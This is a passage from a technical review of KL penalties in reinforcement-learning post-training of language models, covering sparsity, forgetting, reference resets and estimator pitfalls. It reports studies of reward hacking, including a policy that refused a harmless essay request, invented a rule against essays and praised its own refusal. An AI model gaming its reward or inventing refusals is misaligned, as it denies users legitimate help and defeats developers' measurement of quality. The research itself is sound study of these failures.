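The experiment shows that the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are laid out, so it doesn't come only from the training data. It is weaker evidence for the role of principal directions, because a rotation changes which individual weights are small but leaves the matrix's singular values unchanged. For example, rotating the pair 0.020 and 0.001 by 45 degrees gives about 0.013 and 0.015, so neither weight is as small as 0.001 anymore. Shuffling the heads also moves their weights to new positions, which would lower the overlap even if RL changed each head in the same way. A stronger test would undo the rotation and the shuffling after training, then compare the float32 changes.

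### Training a chosen part of the network

Experiments that freeze some weights are better evidence, because they measure what the model learns instead of which stored values change. The test described earlier, in which Zhu and colleagues trained only the principal half of the weights, was one of several on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

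| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | Accuracy after 320 steps (%) | Accuracy after 500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Non-principal weights were more useful than principal ones, and choosing weights by this rule worked better than choosing the same number at random. But the differences were only about one to two points, and rounding may also have affected the test. The model runs on bfloat16 weights, so changes to large weights don't affect its outputs until they are big enough to survive rounding. A model that can change only its principal weights would then learn more slowly, even if those weights were just as useful.

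Another test uses PiSSA, a variant of the low-rank adapter method LoRA. PiSSA splits off the principal part of each weight matrix and trains that part instead of a separate correction. Thinking Machines had suggested that such variants might improve on LoRA, but PiSSA should not help if RL works best away from the principal directions.

Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA on the 1.5-billion-parameter model at three ranks and three learning rates, for 200 steps each. They repeated the comparison at one rank on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA, and it often collapsed at the higher learning rates.

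The lack of a gain fits their account. The collapses are harder to interpret, because the same learning rate can produce changes of different sizes in the two methods. LoRA starts with one of its two thin matrices at zero, so their product, the correction to the weights, also starts at zero. PiSSA starts with both matrices at substantial values, so a step of the same size can change their product much more. PiSSA may therefore have failed because its steps were too large rather than because they went in the wrong directions.

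Shen and colleagues found a clearer difference between training methods by tracking the stable rank of the change in the weights as it built up. Stable rank barely counts directions in which the change is tiny. A change with one singular value of 10 and 99 others of 0.1 has a rank of 100 but a stable rank of only about 1.01. The stable rank grew during SFT, shrank during RL and stayed low during on-policy distillation. When they restricted further training to 16 directions found early in the run, distillation worked about as well as before, but SFT did much worse.

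When Shen and colleagues trained the distilled model on responses it had not just generated, the stable rank followed the same course, so the source of the responses did not seem to control it. Mixing the distillation and RL objectives did change it. These results weaken the idea that on-policy data alone explains the shape of the updates, though the experiment measured their stable rank, not their sparsity.

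### Does sparsity explain why RL forgets less?

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may preserve earlier abilities because it updates far fewer weights. The strongest evidence against this is Shenfeld and colleagues' float32 experiment, in which models performed just as well when nearly every weight changed. The sparsity therefore seems to be a by-product of small updates and the storage format. In their toy experiments, measures of weight change also predicted forgetting only weakly.

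Sparse changes do not guarantee retention either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SimPO, the offline preference method described earlier, left at least 76% of the weights unchanged in four public models. Yet when Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with SimPO, it forgot roughly as much as it did under SFT. In the data comparison, sampling a model's own correct answers once and training on them gave the sparsest result, with 91.2% of weights unchanged, while the version that kept generating new answers left 69.4% unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the first approach caused severe forgetting and the second largely avoided it. These comparisons span different models and settings, so they can't show that sparsity is harmful, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if sparsity protected against forgetting.

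RL's small updates could still limit forgetting, since a model whose weights have barely moved has had little chance to lose anything. But how far the weights move depends heavily on the learning rate and the length of training. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rates for RL and SFT, and SFT still forgot far more. The learning rate may therefore explain much of the difference in sparsity without explaining the difference in forgetting.

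## When is an explicit KL penalty still needed?

Experiments so far give little reason to add a KL penalty when the checker is reliable, the samples are fresh, and the run lasts a few hundred steps. The case for a penalty is stronger when the reward comes from a learned model, the run is very long, the data are stale, or the model must keep a wide range of other abilities. Even in those cases, other methods sometimes work better than a KL penalty.

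### Learned reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how optimising a reward model's score can lower real quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against those models. As the KL between the policy and its starting point grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping, in that it limited how far the policy moved but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

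Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the test with newer models. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, then used those models as judges in GRPO, normally with no KL penalty. When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising while the gold-standard score began to fall.

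Adding a KL penalty did not fix the problem. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a 14-billion-parameter judge of this kind, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. All five settings led to similar reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the reward. The result agrees with Gao's, but it comes from one policy and one judge.

Judges that reasoned before scoring led to a different failure. The policies now scored well with the gold standard too, but through a strange strategy. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the Llama policy refused, invented a rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. A policy trained this way scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, which uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. The original Llama model would presumably almost never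 respond to a harmless request this way, so a KL penalty might have kept the policy from adopting this strategy. But the comparison of β values used only a judge that did not reason, so it did not test this.

### Errors that the starting model already makes

The penalty discourages a policy from producing text that is improbable under π0, whether or not the text is bad. It therefore works best against errors that π0 almost never makes. Dymetman shows that the best policy under a penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends only on that response's reward. If a flawed response earns one point more than any other response, and all the others earn the same, this policy multiplies the odds of the flaw by exp(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty.

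| β | Final share if π0 makes the error 1% of the time | Final share if π0 makes it once in a million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

With β = 0.1, the penalty holds back the rare error but lets the common one rise from 1% to 99.6% of responses. As in the earlier example of language switching, this rise adds only about 4.6 nats of KL per response, so a developer who watched only the average KL per token could easily miss it.

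The same arithmetic explains why the penalty worked for Ziegler and colleagues, whose unpenalised policy produced strings of disconnected words. If each word had a log-probability of −10 under π0, a policy that always produced the same 24-word string would have a KL divergence of 240 nats from π0, and a penalty with β = 0.1 would subtract 24 points from its reward. Flattery, needless length and a favoured layout are much more common in ordinary responses, so a policy that always showed one of them would lose far less reward.

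*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reward hacking gets worse as the policy drifts from the reward model's training data. This is the main argument for the penalty, and is compatible with the calculation above. Staying close keeps the reward model from making new errors on unfamiliar text, but does not correct the errors it already makes on familiar text.

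Some newer methods try to make the reward more accurate instead of limiting the distance from π0. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. Their method maximises

E[r] − γ·‖∇J‖²

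where J is the expected reward and γ sets the strength of the second term. Subtracting the squared length of the gradient steers training towards flatter regions. To estimate the effect, the method moves the weights slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two.

In one run, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. The policy learned to exploit the judge even though the judge could see the correct answers. The gradient grew as the exploitation began and true accuracy collapsed. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse. They also report that gradient regularisation worked better than a KL penalty when the reward came from human preferences, and that it stopped policies from concentrating on format when a rule-based reward gave credit for both format and correctness.

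The theory covers only sharp peaks, so it gives no reason to expect gradient regularisation to avoid a broad, flat region of error. A reward model that consistently overrates long answers may have such a region. The proof also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) deal with errors more directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. During training, a language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and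 gave better final results. Unlike a KL penalty, this method can act against a bad habit that is already common in π0, if the language model detects it.

### Long runs and reference resets

ProRL, the long-trained model discussed earlier, kept its KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser's state. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the change was needed because training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective.

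Each reset removes the penalty for the distance already travelled. In the three-answer example, a β of 0.56 takes the success rate from 60% to 90%. Making that policy the new reference and training to the new optimum raises the success rate to 98.2%, and another reset raises it to 99.7%. In general, m such stages with coefficient β end at the same policy as one stage with coefficient β/m. The penalty still keeps the ratio of A to B at 5:1 in every stage, but it no longer limits the total distance from π0.

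In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, one reset came after continuing a run caused a sharp drop in validation scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. Others came after progress stopped and the KL from the reference suddenly rose. Replacing the reference and clearing the optimiser's state restored stability and allowed further gains.

These observations are weak evidence that long runs need a penalty. The failures occurred even though the runs already had a reference policy. Each reset also changed two things at once, so the improvement may have come from clearing the optimiser. If the accumulated penalty stalled training, removing the penalty would have fixed that too.

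Ackermann and colleagues offer another explanation for why resets help. In their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, resets led the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. If this also happens with other rewards, a reset penalty may help by guiding the optimiser towards these regions rather than by keeping the policy near π0.

Runs without a penalty can also last a long time. Hu and colleagues' run lasted 1,200 steps, and Liu and colleagues' runs lasted up to 1,200. But Liu and colleagues used learned judges, and their runs often ended in reward hacking, so finishing a run does not mean that the policy stayed healthy. Lai and colleagues' penalty-free run was unstable, as described earlier. None of these studies settles the question, because none compares a very long run with a penalty to an otherwise identical run without one.

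### Stale data and mismatched engines

When a system generates responses and trains on separate machines, the policy that generated a response (the sampler, μ) can differ from the policy being trained. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, describes two causes. The sampler may be several updates old, and even with the same weights, the generation software may assign slightly different probabilities because of quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits) or different numerical routines. Training that looks on-policy can therefore be partly off-policy.

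The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by the ratio π(y)/μ(y), much as PPO does for single tokens. This works on average but is very noisy for long responses. Suppose the two log-probabilities differ by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token. Over 10,000 tokens, the total has a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 weighted responses give about as much precision as 370 unweighted ones. If the standard deviation per token doubles to 0.02, that falls to about 18. Clipping the ratios reduces the noise but biases the update.

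Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show how KL regularisation can replace this correction. They ask when an update computed on the sampler's data leaves the best policy unchanged. Without a KL term, the update must weight whole responses by their probability ratios. With a KL term, it can instead use the right baseline, because the best policy then has an unusual property. The quantity

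r(y) − β·log[ π(y) / π0(y) ]

is the same for every response.

In the three-answer example with β = 0.56, the best policy is (0.75, 0.15, 0.10). The quantity is 1 − 0.56 × 0.41 for A and B, and 0 + 0.56 × 1.39 for C, which is about 0.77 in each case. Subtracting the group mean leaves zero for all three answers, whichever policy generated them, so stale data does not push the policy away from the optimum.

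Without the KL term or the ratios, the average update from stale π0 data to the scores of A, B and C remains +0.20, +0.04 and −0.24, even after the current policy has stopped giving answer C. The update also keeps raising A's score relative to B's. Fresh data would not have this effect.

The result is a good theoretical reason to use some KL term with stale data, but the property holds exactly only at the optimum, and only if the model's choice of token fully determines the next state. This is true when the model generates plain text, but not when it calls a software tool that returns unpredictable results. The KL term must also be part of the reward before the group mean is subtracted, whereas standard GRPO adds it to the loss separately.

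The data must also cover enough possible responses. Cao and colleagues prove that if the sampler's data cover the responses that every candidate policy might give, the learned policy's shortfall in regularised reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. If the baseline is lowered by a constant, the data need to cover only the policy that developers want to match. Lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding some SFT on the sampler's responses, which discourages the policy from moving to responses that the data barely cover.

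The reference in the KL term does not have to be π0. Zhang uses the sampler itself and fits the policy to the equation

β·log[ π(y) / μ(y) ] = r(y) − c

by least squares, where c is a constant for each prompt. The probability ratio appears only inside a logarithm, so one extreme ratio distorts the update much less. The method also needs no separate reference model, and a version that works token by token allows for unpredictable tool outputs. But because the sampler is replaced during training, this penalty has the same effect as frequent reference resets. It restrains each stage and leaves the total distance from π0 unlimited.

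### Keeping other abilities

A KL penalty can reduce forgetting, but in the most direct comparison another method did better. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to be helpful and harmless according to a learned reward model. They tested its common sense, reading comprehension and translation. With PPO, they tried KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties preserved more of the old abilities, but some forgetting remained.

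Model averaging gave a much better trade-off between reward and forgetting. It takes the weights before RL, θ0, and the weights after RL, θ, and combines them as

(1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ

with α between 0 and 1. Developers can choose α after training, so one run gives a whole range of models. Each new value of β, by contrast, requires a new run.

Averaging may work so well partly because halving a small change in the weights cuts the KL to about a quarter. If the reward rises quickly at first and then more slowly, the averaged model keeps more than half of the gain. Lin and colleagues instead propose that the two models use partly different features for the same tasks, and that the averaged model can draw on both. In support, they found that averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the older abilities.

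They also tested replay, which mixes pretraining text into RL. Even with four times as much replayed text as RL data, replay did better than averaging only on reading comprehension. The replayed text was about 0.03% of the pretraining data, so it may have left out much of what the model needed to retain.

In each round of their main training method, the current model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts and was then trained with SFT on the response to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. This is close to the Iterative-SFT that caused little forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but here the model kept getting worse at reading comprehension and translation as the reward rose. The two studies used different models, tasks and rewards, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But frequent sampling from the current model evidently does not protect old abilities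 in every setting.

The newer evidence for using the penalty in general is not strong either, since removing it hardly mattered in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. The penalty and model averaging could rank differently on current reasoning models, because Chen and colleagues did not test model averaging, and Lin and colleagues compared the two methods on a small, older model.

### Why is "penalty on" hard to compare with "penalty off"?

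Two runs with the same β may have very different KL penalties, or one may have no working penalty. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) examined three formulas for estimating KL from the policy's own samples. A formula can estimate the KL correctly and still give the wrong gradient when developers put it in the loss.

| Formula, with ρ = π(y)/π0(y) | Average value | Average gradient in the loss |
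|---|---|---|
| log ρ | Reverse KL | Zero |
| log ρ + 1/ρ − 1 | Reverse KL | Gradient of forward KL |
| ½(log ρ)² | Approximates reverse KL when the policies are close | Gradient of reverse KL |

The problem arises because KL depends on the policy both through the log-ratio and through which responses the policy samples, but differentiating the formula on fixed samples accounts only for the log-ratio. An experiment that compares a run using the first formula, log ρ, to a run with β = 0 therefore has no effective penalty in either run.

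GRPO uses the second formula, and the survey's account of ProRL's gradient matches it. This formula pulls the policy towards π0, but through forward KL, which Tang and Munos call "reverse". In the three-answer example with β = 0.56, the intended penalty leads to 90% success and the forward version to 84%. Both keep the 5:1 ratio between the correct answers.

The difference is much larger for a rare exploit. Suppose again that π0 makes an error once in a million responses, and that the error earns one extra point. With β = 0.1, the error appears in 2.2% of responses at the optimum under reverse KL, but in 90% under forward KL. Forward KL mainly penalises the loss of old behaviour, and keeping 10% of the probability on the old responses is enough to make that penalty small. A developer who adds GRPO's usual penalty to prevent reward hacking may therefore get much less protection than they would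 expect from the formula.

In practice, the choice of formula matters little while the policy stays close to π0. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, and the second and third formulas gave similar reward at a given KL. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, so the KL was much larger at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while the gradient from the second formula barely reduced it.

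Another error comes from treating each token separately. An early token can lead to text on which the policy and π0 differ greatly, but a loss that sums separate token penalties doesn't penalize the early token for that later difference. In the imitation experiment, a gradient that included these later effects reduced the KL faster.

How strongly a given β penalizes KL also depends on the scale of the reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which weakens the penalty relative to the original reward by the same factor. For a reward of 0 or 1, a β of 0.05 acts like 0.025 on a prompt with 50% success and like 0.005 on a prompt with 1% success, so the penalty is weaker on the harder prompt.

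The same KL coefficient β may have almost no effect on a chat model but seriously constrain a reasoning model, because the total penalty grows with response length. At β = 0.001, a penalty of one reward point corresponds to 1,000 nats of KL, or one nat per token in a 1,000-token response. Huan and colleagues' RL model moved only 0.084 nats per token on mathematics, if that is the unit of their figure. At that rate, a 1,000-token response would lose 0.084 points, while a 20,000-token response would accumulate 1,680 nats and lose 1.68 points.

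### What the penalty costs

One drawback of a KL penalty is that the reference model takes up memory and computation. In bfloat16, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter reference take up about 64 gigabytes, though it needs less of both than the policy because it has no gradients or optimiser state.

A larger drawback is that the penalty limits what the policy can learn. The earlier calculation for rare errors also applies to rare correct solutions. With β = 0.1, if π0 solves a problem once in a million attempts, the success rate at the penalised optimum is only 2.2%. The penalty restricts a useful discovery as much as an exploit with the same reward and initial probability. Learning from easier problems does not remove this limit, because the limit applies to the final policy however training reaches it.

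Ackermann and colleagues report that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo have dropped it for rule-based rewards. Liu and colleagues also left it out because it did not help when they trained their reasoning judges, which were rewarded by comparing each predicted score with the known one. SimpleRL-Zoo and ProRL, however, kept it. The table shows how strong the case for a penalty is in each condition.

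| Condition | Main evidence | Case for a penalty towards π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable checker, fresh data, moderate run | Chen and colleagues saw little change without it in most settings; Hu and colleagues got better results without it | Weak |
| Learned reward, with errors that π0 almost never makes | Ziegler and colleagues' policy produced gibberish without it | Strong, if β is large enough and the gradient is correct |
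| Learned reward, with errors that π0 already makes | Liu and colleagues found similar reward hacking at five values of β; the odds calculation suggests why | Weak; correcting the reward is more direct |
| Very long run | ProRL and *Scaling Up RL* needed resets; no matched run without a penalty | Unsettled |
| Stale data or mismatched engines | Cao and colleagues prove that a KL term can replace probability ratios | Good in theory for some KL term, but Zhang uses the sampler as the reference |
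| Retaining other abilities | Lin and colleagues found partial benefits and did better with model averaging | Moderate; averaging is worth trying first |
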